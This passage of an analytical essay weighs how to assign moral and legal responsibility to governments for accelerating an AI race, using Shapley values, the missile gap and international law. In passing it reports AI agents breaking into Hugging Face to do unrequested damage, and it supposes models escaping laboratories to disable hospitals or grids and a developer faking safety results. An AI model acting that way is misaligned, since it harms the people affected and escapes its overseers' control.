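The main problem is that computing power doesn't measure what a government did, and perfect data wouldn't solve that. Companies owned about 80% of the computing power in the dataset, up from 40% in 2019. Some computing power is used for safety tests. American export controls reduce the computing power China can buy, so they would lower the amount China owed whether or not they made the race more dangerous. Computing power is a better guide to a government's capacity to act, because a country that hosts the machines can inspect them or switch them off.

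### Harm that takes two

Contribution is hardest to divide when two states make each other more dangerous. Suppose state A's policies alone would cause 10 units of expected harm and state B's alone would cause 5, but together they cause 40. The extra 25 units come from the interaction. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, assigns each party the average amount it adds to the total across every order in which the parties could join.

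| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A joins first | 10 | 30 |
| B joins first | 35 | 5 |
| Average | 22.5 | 17.5 |

A is therefore responsible for 22.5 units and B for 17.5, so they would pay about 56 and 44 of a bill of 100. In the earlier puzzle about hostile speeches and poor security, whichever came first added 40 points of danger and the other added 20. The method also resolves that puzzle, by assigning 30 points to each.

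With two parties, the Shapley value always splits the interaction equally. Miller gives a good example of when this is fair. Ten travellers load their bags onto one camel, which collapses under the ninth person's bags. Everyone could foresee the collapse and nobody could leave their bags behind, so the loading order doesn't matter and they share the blame equally.

But Miller thinks climate change is different, because early emitters couldn't foresee the harm and later ones could have cut back. Responsibility for an AI race could be unequal in the same way. If B joined late, knew the danger and could easily have stayed out, it might be responsible for all 25 extra units, which would leave A with 10 and B with 30. If A knew that its threats would leave B no reasonable choice, A might be responsible for 35 and B for only 5. The Shapley value is the same in both cases, because it depends on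 how much harm each combination causes and not on what anyone knew.

Each government's share also depends on which parties we count. Suppose neither government's policies would do any harm without the AI companies, and the companies would do none without the policies. If we count the companies as a third party, A's share falls from 22.5 to about 13.3, B's falls to about 10.8, and the companies get about 15.8. A government could therefore reduce what it owes just by persuading others to count more parties as responsible.

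We would also need to know how much harm each state would cause alone, and nobody has measured this for AI. The method is best used to check whether a proposed division is roughly fair. It also doesn't settle what happens if B refuses to pay. Barry thinks it would be fairest for all the polluters to share Sally's compensation, but doubts that one of them would owe only a tiny fraction if the others couldn't be made to pay.

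### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Climate policy has a principle for this kind of disagreement. Under the 1992 United Nations climate convention, countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should take the lead. Every country has a duty to protect the climate, but how much it must do depends on its contribution to the problem and its means. According to E-International Relations' *Climate Justice after the ICJ*, the International Court of Justice treated the principle as relevant to all of states' climate obligations.

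An AI version would give every state some duties, such as reporting serious accidents, and heavier ones to states with frontier developers or large incomes. The argument for dividing financial duties this way is strong. Leading states probably added most of the danger and have gained most of the profits, and they could pay for safety research without cutting essential services such as hospitals. A country such as Chad has no frontier developer to restrain and much better uses for its budget.

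A state can be advantaged in wealth but not in AI, or the reverse. Norway is rich but has no leading AI developer, while China has leading developers but is much poorer per person than the United States. A rule that put heavier burdens on "advantaged" states would have to specify which kind of advantage counts. The best approach is probably to ask rich states for money and states with frontier developers for inspections and safety rules. The United States would then owe both.

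Climate policy also shows how such rules go wrong. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emission limits only for developed countries. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any such agreement, and the United States never ratified the protocol. China, which had no binding limit, became the largest emitter within about a decade. The leading states in AI could change much faster, so any list of them would need frequent revision.

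But treating every country the same can be worse. In *Climate Change and Ethics*, Hayward describes the objection that giving countries emission rights in proportion to their existing emissions entrenches inequalities. An AI treaty that froze every country's computing power at its current level would likewise preserve the American lead and prevent poorer countries from ever building much computing power of their own.

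Heavier limits on AI development are harder to justify than heavier payments, because a limit on a careful leader may help a careless rival. Whether the leading state should slow down first therefore depends on how others would respond as well as on what it owes. There is also no world government that can make a leading state pay. Miller thinks states will mostly keep to a climate agreement if they believe its costs are fair and others are complying. He also observes that negotiators tend to choose the principle of fairness that suits their own country. For AI, the United States would presumably prefer that each country pay the same amount per person, and China would prefer that payments be proportional to computing power.

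## Weighing the defences a government can raise

A government accused of worsening an AI race can deny that it made a difference, or admit that it did but claim an excuse or a good reason. A good excuse may remove only the blame, as with Miller's innocent polluter, who still has to clean up the river.

### "The rival would have raced anyway"

If China would try to build superintelligence as fast as it could whatever Washington did, American restraint might give up the lead without making anyone safer. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of argument in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Glover, 2003, in Polish translation). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist admits that the research is bad but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses.

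Glover judges acts by their consequences, so he can't just dismiss this excuse. But he distinguishes having no effect from having a small one. A vote has no effect on who wins an election unless it makes or breaks a tie. Running a heater during a power shortage has a small effect, because it might make a blackout last a hundredth of a second longer.

Glover uses a story to show why small effects count. In it, 100 armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. They return a week later but feel guilty, so each takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls instead. No villager would notice losing one bean, but all the lunches are gone. Each bandit has still taken 100 beans, and Glover holds each responsible for a hundredth of the total harm.

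Small accelerations in AI development add up. If 50 permits each bring a dangerous system forward by a week, together they bring it forward by almost a year, so the government can't excuse each permit by saying that a week makes no difference. It could more plausibly claim that announcing an eleventh American project had no effect if China had already decided to race after seeing the first ten.

The scientist's excuse also depends on there being only one job, which another scientist will fill if he refuses it. But if the United States joins a race that China is already running, it adds a second racer. Suppose China racing alone would create a 10% chance of disaster, and both racing would create a 15% chance. The defence applies to the 10 points of risk that would exist anyway, but not to the 5 that American entry adds. Washington might reply that its entry reduces the danger because an American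 victory would be safer. It would then be claiming that its entry makes a difference, and would need evidence for that.

The defence fails if the rival's choice depends on what the government does. Glover calls some such effects on others' choices spirals. For example, when people stop buying a currency, others lose confidence in it and stop buying too. Talk of a race can start a spiral in a trust dilemma, because each side's haste gives the other a reason to hurry.

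Some rivals don't respond to restraint. Michael Krepon recalls in *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) that Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, thought the Soviets built up whether America did or not. China's drive to make its own chips may now continue whatever Washington does, since Beijing discouraged purchases of American chips that Washington was willing to sell. There is much less evidence that China would race to superintelligence even if America held back. Washington could test this by slowing one visible project for a few months and watching how Beijing responded.

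Some philosophers think it can be wrong to take part even when it makes no difference. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of class notes on Glover's essay, points out that failing to do your share can be unfair even if nobody has to work harder as a result. Bernard Williams raised a different objection with the case of a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. If he shoots one himself, they will free the rest. Williams thought it wasn't obvious that he should, because what we do ourselves matters as well as what happens.

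Glover replies that people who refuse in such cases keep their own hands clean while someone else is left worse off. This seems right for governments, since a president who held back only to feel innocent would be risking other people's safety. But it doesn't show that a government owes nothing after it joins the race. Each of Barry's polluters owed compensation, even though the woman would still have died if any one of them had not polluted.

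### "We acted in self-defence"

A government may say that it raced because it had good reason to fear a rival, but the rival may say the same. This is the security dilemma that Scharre sees in AI. The political scientist John Herz, who named the dilemma in 1950, argued that it arises because states have no world government to protect them and can't be sure what others intend.

Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A wall around a city shouldn't worry the neighbours much. An AI model that finds flaws in software is more worrying, because its owner could use it to repair its own computers or break into someone else's, and other states can't tell which from a satellite photograph of a data centre.

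Even a purely defensive weapon can look threatening, because a country that can block retaliation has less to fear from striking first. In September 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained why he opposed a nationwide system for shooting down Soviet missiles. According to a summary of the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he expected Moscow to respond by building enough missiles to cancel out the advantage.

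A state that pleads self-defence therefore needs to show more than sincere fear. It should have tested its evidence with people who don't profit from the fear, and considered how its rival would read the response. It should have used a less threatening measure if one would have protected it equally well. It should also have kept reassessing the threat, because a fear that was reasonable one year may not be the next. International law also has a narrower plea of necessity.

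### The missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to the United States, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out such missiles like sausages. American officials began to fear a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour. The table shows how many intercontinental missiles they thought the Soviets would have ready around mid-1961.

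| Estimate | Soviet missiles |
|---|---|
| Joint intelligence estimate, August 1958 | perhaps 500, in 1961 or 1962 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 |
| Joint estimate, earlier in 1961 | 50–100 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Actual number | about 4 |

The 1960 figures come from the memo *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), which also gives the Air Force's forecast of 700 missiles by mid-1963. The State Department's Office of the Historian has published the documents behind the two 1961 estimates, including the September *National Intelligence Estimate*. The actual number of Soviet missiles is uncertain, since some accounts say ten. By one count the United States had 57.

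The early mistake was mostly honest. American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev was bluffing, so he deserves some of the blame for the scare. But the Air Force expected four times as many Soviet missiles as the Army and Navy did, and it would also operate most of America's new missiles. Given that disagreement, a careful government would have sought better evidence before acting on the highest figure. America's first spy satellites did provide better evidence.

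John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In an interview kept by the National Security Archive, McNamara says that the Air Force's report was leaked to Kennedy and that the report was an honest mistake. McNamara learned of the error about three weeks after taking office and told reporters in February 1961. The White House contradicted him the next day. About six weeks later, Kennedy told Congress that the country had not led the world in missile strength, and began a large build-up.

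Voters who believed in the missile gap in 1960 had a reasonable excuse, but by the spring of 1961 Kennedy's administration had a much weaker one, because its own defence secretary had looked at the evidence and found no gap.

### McNamara's explanation

McNamara said in the 1967 speech that the United States had more warheads than it had planned or needed. By his account, the Soviets had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many more, so Washington bought enough to be safe. He said it would have built fewer if it had known what Moscow was planning. He called the decision justified and "necessitated by a lack of accurate information". He also said that the Soviets had built up partly in response, because they could have mistaken the American build-up for preparations to strike first.

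McNamara said in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967) that the resulting arsenal included more than 2,200 weapons on alert. Delivering 400 of them would have destroyed over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

He also said that planners had to assume "a worst plausible case". This is a sensible rule for one country, but it can be disastrous when two countries follow it. Suppose each wants twice as many missiles as the other has. If one starts with 10, the other buys 20, the first then wants 40, and the second wants 80. This could happen even if both were honest about their fears and counted the missiles accurately.

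The journalist I. F. Stone didn't believe that poor information explained the build-up. In a 1968 review of McNamara's book in The New York Review of Books, he argued that Kennedy and McNamara had built extra missiles to placate the generals and the aircraft industry, who were angry about plans to cancel a new bomber. He also pointed out that in December 1960 a Soviet diplomat had warned two future Kennedy advisers that his country would not sit still if the new administration rearmed on a large scale.

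Stone's evidence about motives is thin, since it rests partly on a guess in a memoir by Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger. McNamara would find it harder to explain a December 1962 conversation, reproduced by Arms Control Wonk, in which he advised Kennedy to take the number of weapons the country required, "double it and buy it". The intelligence estimate had fallen to 10–25 launchers more than a year earlier. McNamara said he couldn't risk having too few weapons, but he was choosing to buy more than he thought reasonable.

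The build-up may also have mattered less to Moscow than McNamara believed. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter called the idea that each side's weapons drove the other's a "portentous tautology". Krepon takes the middle view that the two countries always competed but didn't always move in step, which is compatible with McNamara's claim that the Soviets were responding "in part".

The missile gap shows that an honest mistake can excuse a government, but only until officials learn the truth or could easily have learned it. McNamara's account shows that such a mistake can also make the rival more dangerous, so the government may still owe something for its contribution.

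The 2023 Harvard International Review article *A Race to Extinction* compares American fears about Chinese AI to the missile gap, and estimated that Chinese language models were one to three years behind American ones. Chinese developers have since come much closer, so the comparison is now misleading about their capabilities. It is more useful as a warning about judging Beijing's intentions, which American officials know less about, just as in 1961 they knew less about Soviet plans than about Soviet missiles.

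Washington would have a good claim of self-defence if its intelligence agencies had found strong evidence that Beijing was racing to build superintelligence, and if it had chosen policies that were unlikely to make Beijing race harder. The claim would fail if the agencies had found no such race and officials kept saying there was one.

### "Companies did it, not us"

A government could argue that OpenAI and Google should answer for their own choices. They decide when to release their models, and no official ordered them to shorten their tests. They also began competing for commercial reasons, before most of the policies in question existed.

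Hart and Honoré, whose work Wright's test of causation builds on, argued that a free, deliberate and informed act by someone else usually breaks the chain of responsibility. If a shopkeeper sells a man a kitchen knife and the man stabs someone, we blame the man and not the shopkeeper. But we would also blame the shopkeeper if he had urged the man to do it or had known of his plan.

Sometimes a person's free choice doesn't break the chain of causation, because someone else had a duty to guard against that choice. In the English case of *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator went out and left a client's house unlocked after she had asked him to lock it, and a thief stole her jewellery. The thief acted freely, but the court still held the decorator liable because locking the door was meant to keep thieves out.

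The defence works best when a company does something that officials neither wanted nor could have expected. If a developer gives the Energy Department faked safety results to get time on its supercomputers, then releases a dangerous model, the developer deserves nearly all the blame, even though the department helped. The defence also works for old research grants, because the officials who approved them couldn't have foreseen how companies would use the results.

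A government's defence that companies made their own choices is much weaker when it encouraged the choice that caused the harm. The White House has told American developers that they are in a race and must win it. It could say that it never asked them to be careless, but a factory manager who doubles everyone's quota and never checks the safety guards shares the blame when workers remove them. To use this defence, a government should be able to show that it checked whether companies were still testing their models properly as they sped up.

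Congress's position is more like the decorator's, because part of its job is to protect the public from dangerous products. Competition also limits each company's choice, although the pauses of 2026 show that OpenAI and Anthropic still had some.

Blaming a government doesn't mean blaming companies less. A hired killer and the client who pays him can both be fully guilty of murder. Compensation is different, because victims need to be paid in full only once. A government could pay them first, then recover some of the cost from the companies through taxes or lawsuits.

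### "Nobody could have known"

A government has a weak defence if it claims that AI suddenly became dangerous in a way no one had predicted. People have publicly predicted such dangers for years, and governments have responded to some of these predictions.

| Warning | Official answer |
|---|---|
| 2014: Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* argues that people could lose control of advanced AI | October 2016: a White House report says that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy |
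| March 2023: an open letter asks developers to pause their largest training runs for six months, and governments to step in if they refuse | October 2023: Biden orders developers to report safety tests, but doesn't order a pause |
| May 2023: the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a statement that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war | November 2023: the United States, China and other countries agree at Bletchley Park that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
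| January 2025: an international scientific report discusses loss of control, and says that experts disagree about how likely it is | February 2025: Vance tells the Paris summit that he has come to talk about opportunity rather than safety |

In September 2026 the warning came from the companies themselves, when Amodei called for them to coordinate on the pace of progress and Altman agreed. Within two days President Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Axios. He later said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. That day he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies that provides for internal controls and outside auditors.

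The defence was strong in 2016, when no AI system could hold a decent conversation. By November 2023 it was much weaker, because the US government had signed a statement that AI could be catastrophic. By September 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so officials also had a real example of AI systems doing serious damage nobody had asked for.

Officials can still say that they knew about the risk and reasonably thought it was small. Experts do disagree. In September 2026 the Brookings podcast *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* was still discussing whether fears about human extinction were drawing attention away from more immediate threats. The companies' advice was mixed too. Harvard International Review reports that Altman and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned Congress that regulation would slow American companies and benefit China.

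A government that says it considered the risk has to show that it did. It could produce the studies it ordered or explain why it thought the warnings were wrong, but a remark about the president's intelligence does not explain this.

Officials can know that AI is dangerous without knowing that a particular policy makes it more so. But even if the officials who wrote the October 2022 chip controls can plead ignorance, their successors have had years to look at the effects, and keeping a policy is also a decision. A drug company may be innocent when it launches a pill with an unknown side effect, but not if it keeps selling the pill after doctors report the side effect.

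A government also can't easily combine this defence with self-defence. If it raced because it thought whoever built superintelligence first could dominate the world, it knew the technology was powerful enough to be very dangerous.

### "The benefits outweigh the harm"

AI could cure diseases and make poor countries richer, so a government might say that speeding it up was worth the risk. This is the only one of the five defences that could justify racing even if the government knew the dangers and caused them.

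The only relevant benefits are those the policy added. If a policy brings a malaria cure forward from 2036 to 2034, it gets credit for two years of saved lives, because the cure was coming anyway. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so that is about 1.2 million lives. A policy that added about 0.015 percentage points to the chance of human extinction would cause as many deaths in expectation, even ignoring future generations.

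Someone more hopeful about AI would reach a different answer. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent half of those deaths, getting it two years sooner would save 60 million lives, and the policy could raise extinction risk by about 0.7 percentage points before the expected deaths outnumbered the lives saved. The defence therefore depends heavily on how many lives earlier AI would save and how much extinction risk the policy adds. Nobody knows either number, and governments that want to race have a reason to be optimistic about both.

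The policy may not be justified even if its total gains outweigh the danger, because the gains and the danger may fall on different people. The shopkeeper in Bolivia from the earlier example may gain little for years if she can't afford the new medicines, but she would die in the same catastrophe as American shareholders.

The shopkeeper also hasn't agreed to the risk. A patient can agree to a dangerous operation because the possible benefit is hers and she can refuse. A drug company can't secretly test a medicine on a village, even if it expects the villagers to be better off. Governments could accept or reject shared safety rules on behalf of their citizens, since asking eight billion people about AI policy is impossible. The Associated Press reported that Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council in September 2026, but being told about a risk isn't the same as agreeing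 to it, and most countries don't have a seat on the council.

The defence is strongest when the same people get the benefits and bear the risk, and when they had a real chance to say no. It fails if most of the benefits would have come soon anyway, or if a slower policy would have delivered nearly all of them with much less danger.

Economists sometimes use a weaker standard, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. It counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. Suppose an AI policy is worth 100 to the United States and imposes expected harm of 30 on other countries. The policy passes the test because the United States could pay them 40 and keep 60. But if the United States pays nothing, the other countries are still 30 worse off. A government that emphasizes its policy's large benefits is therefore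 also showing that it can afford to compensate the people it put at risk.

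## Testing the claim under international law

A government can owe something morally without owing it legally. A legal claim needs a rule that already bound the government when it acted. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out how such claims work in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles aren't a treaty, but the International Court of Justice (2025), the UN's main court, relied on them repeatedly in its advisory opinion on climate change. A claim goes through four steps.

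1. Attribution. The conduct must be the state's own.
2. Breach. The conduct must violate a duty that bound the state at the time.
3. Excuses. The state may have a legally recognised reason for what it did, such as necessity.
4. Consequences. A responsible state must stop, and must repair any damage it caused.

A state is responsible under international law only if it broke a rule, however much damage it did. A claimant has to prove damage to get compensation, but not to show that the state is responsible. No international court has ruled on responsibility for an AI race, so critics have to argue by analogy from cases about fumes, mines, rivers and nuclear weapons.

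### Whose conduct counts

Under international law, the acts and omissions of a state's organs count as the state's own conduct. For the United States, this includes the president's orders, the Commerce Department's export controls and Congress's failure to pass a law. The policies that critics say accelerated the race are therefore easy to attribute to the state.

It is much harder to attribute the conduct of OpenAI or Google to a state. Under the Articles, a private company's conduct counts as the state's mainly in three situations: the company is using public powers that the law gave it, as when it runs a prison; it is acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control; or the state later adopts the conduct as its own.

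The legal test for control is hard to meet. The United States financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels who fought Nicaragua's government in the 1980s. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that this didn't make the contras' abuses American conduct, because nobody had shown that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they took place. But the court did hold the United States responsible for its own acts, including arming the rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. By the court's standard, a $200 million Pentagon contract doesn't make a developer's mistakes American conduct, but if the Pentagon ordered the developer to break into a foreign network, the United States would be responsible for the break-in.

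A state also has to do more than approve of private conduct to adopt it as its own. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, their attack wasn't at first Iran's own act, though Iran broke its duty to protect the embassy. The occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and decided to continue it. A president's boast that American companies are winning at AI therefore doesn't make their accidents acts of the United States.

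A claim about an AI race should therefore usually rest on the state's own policy or its failure to regulate. The court took this approach in its opinion on climate change, where it said that a state may be responsible for failing to limit emissions by private companies. A claimant then does not have to attribute the companies' emissions to the state.

### Which duty the government broke

The claim is most likely to fail at the second step. No treaty forbids countries from racing to build AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* describes a 2024 Council of Europe convention as the first binding treaty on AI's risks, but the convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and doesn't specifically address the risk of extinction. Its drafters deliberately kept its principles general.

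Trade law is more specific, but it protects trade rather than safety. China began a World Trade Organization dispute over the American chip controls in December 2022. If China won, it would have shown only that the controls wrongly restricted trade, not that they made anyone less safe.

The best candidate is the customary duty to prevent serious harm to other countries. Customary law consists of rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. One source of the duty is the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which concerned a Canadian smelter whose fumes damaged land in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let people use its territory in ways that cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury.

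Another source is the *Corfu Channel* case. Mines in Albanian waters badly damaged two British destroyers in 1946 and killed more than 40 sailors. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the court found that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. It said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

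The duty to prevent harm is a duty of due diligence, so a state must take proper care but doesn't have to guarantee the result. Suppose AI systems escape from laboratories in two countries and disable hospitals abroad. One government had ordered independent tests and made the laboratory fix the faults they found. The other had never checked for faults. Although the damage is the same, only the second government has clearly broken its duty.

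In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice said that proper care requires a state to have suitable laws and enforce them. The state should also assess the risks of major projects, and sometimes it must warn and consult other countries. The court expects more care when harm is more likely or more serious, and from states with more money and expertise.

States must also seek the information they need to judge a risk. This makes revoking Biden's reporting rules harder to defend, unless the government found another way to get the test results, which it has the money and experts to do.

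Two problems remain in applying this duty to an AI race. First, the precedents mostly concern the environment. Second, the International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on cross-border harm cover only harm caused by an activity's physical consequences, and their commentary excludes harm from economic policies. The articles would therefore cover an engineered virus that spread from an American laboratory to Mexico, but not a speech that persuaded the Chinese government to speed up its AI development.

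If American chip controls led a Chinese developer to skip its tests, and its model then shut down Vietnam's power grid, Vietnam would have a plausible claim against China for failing to supervise the developer. Its claim against the United States would be very weak, because the harm came through decisions made in China. The duty to prevent harm is much easier to apply to AI accidents than to the race that makes them more likely.

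The other problem is that the feared disaster hasn't happened. Under the 2001 Articles, a state breaks a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. The court applied this rule to genocide in 2007. It was stricter in the climate opinion, where it said that a state commits a wrongful act if it fails to exercise due diligence. But climate change was already doing serious damage, so the opinion doesn't clearly settle whether a state is responsible when there is only a risk.

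Duties to assess risks and warn others largely avoid this problem. In 2010 the court found that Uruguay had broken a treaty by authorising pulp mills on a shared river without properly notifying Argentina, even though Argentina hadn't proved harmful pollution. A critic today could more easily argue that a government failed to assess AI risks or warn its neighbours than that it failed to prevent a future catastrophe. But Uruguay's duty came from a treaty about one river, and no treaty requires such warnings about AI.

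### Precaution and the right to life

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue that international law requires states to regulate AI. They rely partly on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that it is a general principle of international law and now covers any risk to humanity's existence. They also rely on human rights law, which requires states to protect people's lives. Since experts generally agree that AI has some chance of causing extinction, they conclude that these duties apply even though nobody knows how large the chance is.

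In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice agreed that a state fails in its duty of care if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". This is a better test than a chance of harm above zero, which almost any technology would meet. AI meets the Court's test fairly easily, since the United States itself agreed at Bletchley Park that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

The court supports the argument less than it first seems to. It said that precaution, where it applies, guides how much care states must take under their existing duty to protect the environment. Precaution makes that duty stricter but doesn't create a new one. Druzin and his co-authors also concede that lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle.

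They must therefore base the duty on the right to life, and it is unclear how far that right protects people in other countries. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty involved, requires each party to ensure the rights of people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The court reads this to include people abroad when a state exercises jurisdiction over them, for example in territory it occupies. In the text the United Nations published, the court declined to say when else a state has jurisdiction outside its borders.

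Other bodies have disagreed about whether states owe human rights duties to people abroad. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee said that states must consider activities at home that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on lives abroad. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to let six young Portuguese people sue 32 other countries over their emissions. The United States has long denied that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights binds it outside its own territory, and China has signed the covenant without ratifying it. The argument is much stronger for an American who wants the US government to regulate OpenAI than for someone in Bolivia.

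A government could also claim that if a rival's superintelligence would be a catastrophe, precaution might favour building one first. But being cautious about one danger doesn't allow a government to ignore another. Even a government with good reason to race could require developers to test their models and report accidents.

The argument is therefore a good reason to apply existing duties strictly, but a weak basis for claiming compensation. It concerns whether a state regulated AI, while a claim about a race must also show how the failure to regulate affected others. The paper's case for regulation would be just as strong if only one country were building AI.

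### What the court said about climate change

The International Court of Justice's climate opinion of July 2025 is the closest thing to a precedent, because it deals with a global danger that many countries and companies create together. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, calls the duty to regulate private companies the opinion's "golden thread". She also recounts how a campaign begun by law students and led by Vanuatu persuaded the UN General Assembly to request the opinion. The judges were unanimous. Advisory opinions aren't binding, but Foster expects advisers to governments and international organisations to take this one seriously.

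According to the text published by the United Nations, a state may commit a wrongful act by failing to protect the climate, including by granting exploration licences or subsidies for fossil fuels. The wrongful act is the state's failure to meet its duties, not the emissions themselves. The same reasoning would cover a government that gave out permits and tax breaks for data centres without taking proper care over what companies did in them, but only if some duty covers the danger from AI.

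The court also held that a state seeking compensation must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury it suffered. It rejected some countries' argument that nobody could trace climate damage to a particular state, as well as other countries' request that it presume the causal link.

For climate change, proving causation requires two links. If a flood destroys a town, the claimant must show that climate change contributed to the flood, and then how much of the damage came from a particular state's wrongful conduct. Climate science can often help with the first link. The court conceded that the causal connection is weaker than with local pollution, but said that claimants could still prove it case by case.

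A state is still responsible for its part in a harm when others contributed to it. The court said that an injured country may claim against one responsible state without claiming against the others, and that judges can divide the damage among them. It added that states must consider how their activities combine with those of others, even when each activity looks insignificant alone. This is close to Glover's view of the bandits and the beans. Under this reasoning, a government would struggle to argue that its rival's misconduct excuses its own.

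### What carries over to AI

The opinion's method carries over to AI better than its evidence does.

| Issue | Climate change | AI race |
|---|---|---|
| Government support for industry | Subsidies and licences can be part of a breach | Permits and tax breaks could be too, if a duty covers AI danger |
| Private companies | States must regulate emitters | States would have to regulate developers, on the same condition |
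| Several responsible states | A victim can claim against one alone | The same rule should apply |
| Each state's contribution | Scientists can estimate its emissions and add them up | No agreed unit of danger exists |
| Scientific evidence | Shows that emissions are already causing serious harm | Experts disagree about how likely a disaster is |
| Treaties | Three climate treaties help to define proper care | No treaty limits the race |
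| Who may complain | Any state | Unsettled |

The biggest difference from climate change is measurement. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whether it comes from Ohio or Shanxi, so scientists can add up a country's emissions over many decades. Computing power isn't an equivalent measure for AI races, because it doesn't show what a government did. Some policies do harm by changing what a rival does, and an inventory of chips wouldn't capture that.

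The treaties matter because they give judges a definite standard. If a country accepted a target under the Kyoto Protocol, a judge can compare its conduct with that target. For AI, a judge would have to use company policies, technical standards and non-binding declarations such as the Bletchley Declaration to decide what due diligence requires. The court has said that non-binding standards can help to define due diligence, but these documents are vague about what a government must do.

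Foster points out that customary climate duties bind the United States even after it leaves the Paris Agreement. This is encouraging for critics, because the US government can't avoid every duty by refusing to sign treaties. But customary law grows out of what states do and accept as law, and the leading states in AI have mostly encouraged their developers to go faster.

The climate opinion applies directly to one part of the AI race, the power plants that supply data centres. The court thinks states should assess the climate effects of especially large projects, while Trump's permitting order told agencies to lighten environmental reviews. A claim about those emissions would have a much firmer legal basis than one about superintelligence, but it would not make AI models safer.

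### Necessity and other excuses

If a critic proved a breach, the United States might reply that it had to race because China was racing. Self-defence wouldn't help much, because it deals with armed attacks, and a rival's research programme isn't one. A state can also break a duty in response to another state's breach, but only to make that state comply, so the United States would have to show that China had broken the law first.

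Necessity is the more natural plea. Under the 2001 Articles, a state can rely on it only if breaking its duty is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The breach must not seriously damage an essential interest of the states owed that duty, or of the world as a whole. The plea also fails if the state contributed to the emergency.

Hungary made this plea after abandoning work on a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia in 1989, arguing that the project threatened the environment and Budapest's drinking water. The court rejected the plea in 1997. It found that the dangers were too uncertain and distant, that Hungary could have dealt with them in other ways, and that Hungary had helped cause the situation.

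A government in an AI race would have trouble with every condition. It would need evidence that its rival was close to a dangerous breakthrough. It would have to explain why it couldn't test its own models or propose a joint slowdown. If its policy risked human extinction, it could hardly claim that no one else's essential interests were at stake. And a government whose threats helped to start the race would have contributed to the emergency.

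A successful plea makes the conduct lawful only while the emergency lasts, and the Articles leave open whether the state should compensate those it harmed. In moral philosophy, Barry similarly thinks that people can owe compensation for justified acts.

### Stopping the policy and repairing the damage

A state that has broken its duty must end the breach if it is continuing. The International Court of Justice said this may require the state to revoke laws or other official measures. In some cases the state must also promise not to repeat the breach. These duties apply whether or not anyone has suffered harm.

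Repair requires damage. It can take the form of compensation, restitution (restoring what the victim lost), or satisfaction, such as an apology or a court's declaration that the state acted unlawfully. If a claimant can prove damage but not its exact size, judges may in exceptional cases award a single sum that seems fair.

Until an AI disaster happens, a critic with a good legal claim therefore has a much more realistic hope of changing a policy than of collecting money. The main exception is money a country has already had to spend, for example on repairing computers after a breach. The country would still have to show that the other state's wrongful act caused the expense.

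The court also said that any country may demand that a state stop breaking its climate duties, because all countries have an interest in protecting shared resources such as the atmosphere. Only injured countries can claim reparation for themselves. Humanity's survival seems at least as much a common interest as protecting the atmosphere, so the same rule might sensibly apply to AI, though no court has said so.

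### When a small country sued over an arms race

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands filed claims at the International Court of Justice against the nine countries it believed to have nuclear weapons, trying to hold them legally responsible for the nuclear arms race. It had a strong reason to care because the United States repeatedly tested nuclear weapons there between 1946 and 1958, though compensation for those tests is a separate issue.

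The Marshall Islands had a legal advantage that critics of the AI race don't have. Article VI of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires each party to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the court said unanimously that states must also bring the negotiations on nuclear disarmament to a conclusion.

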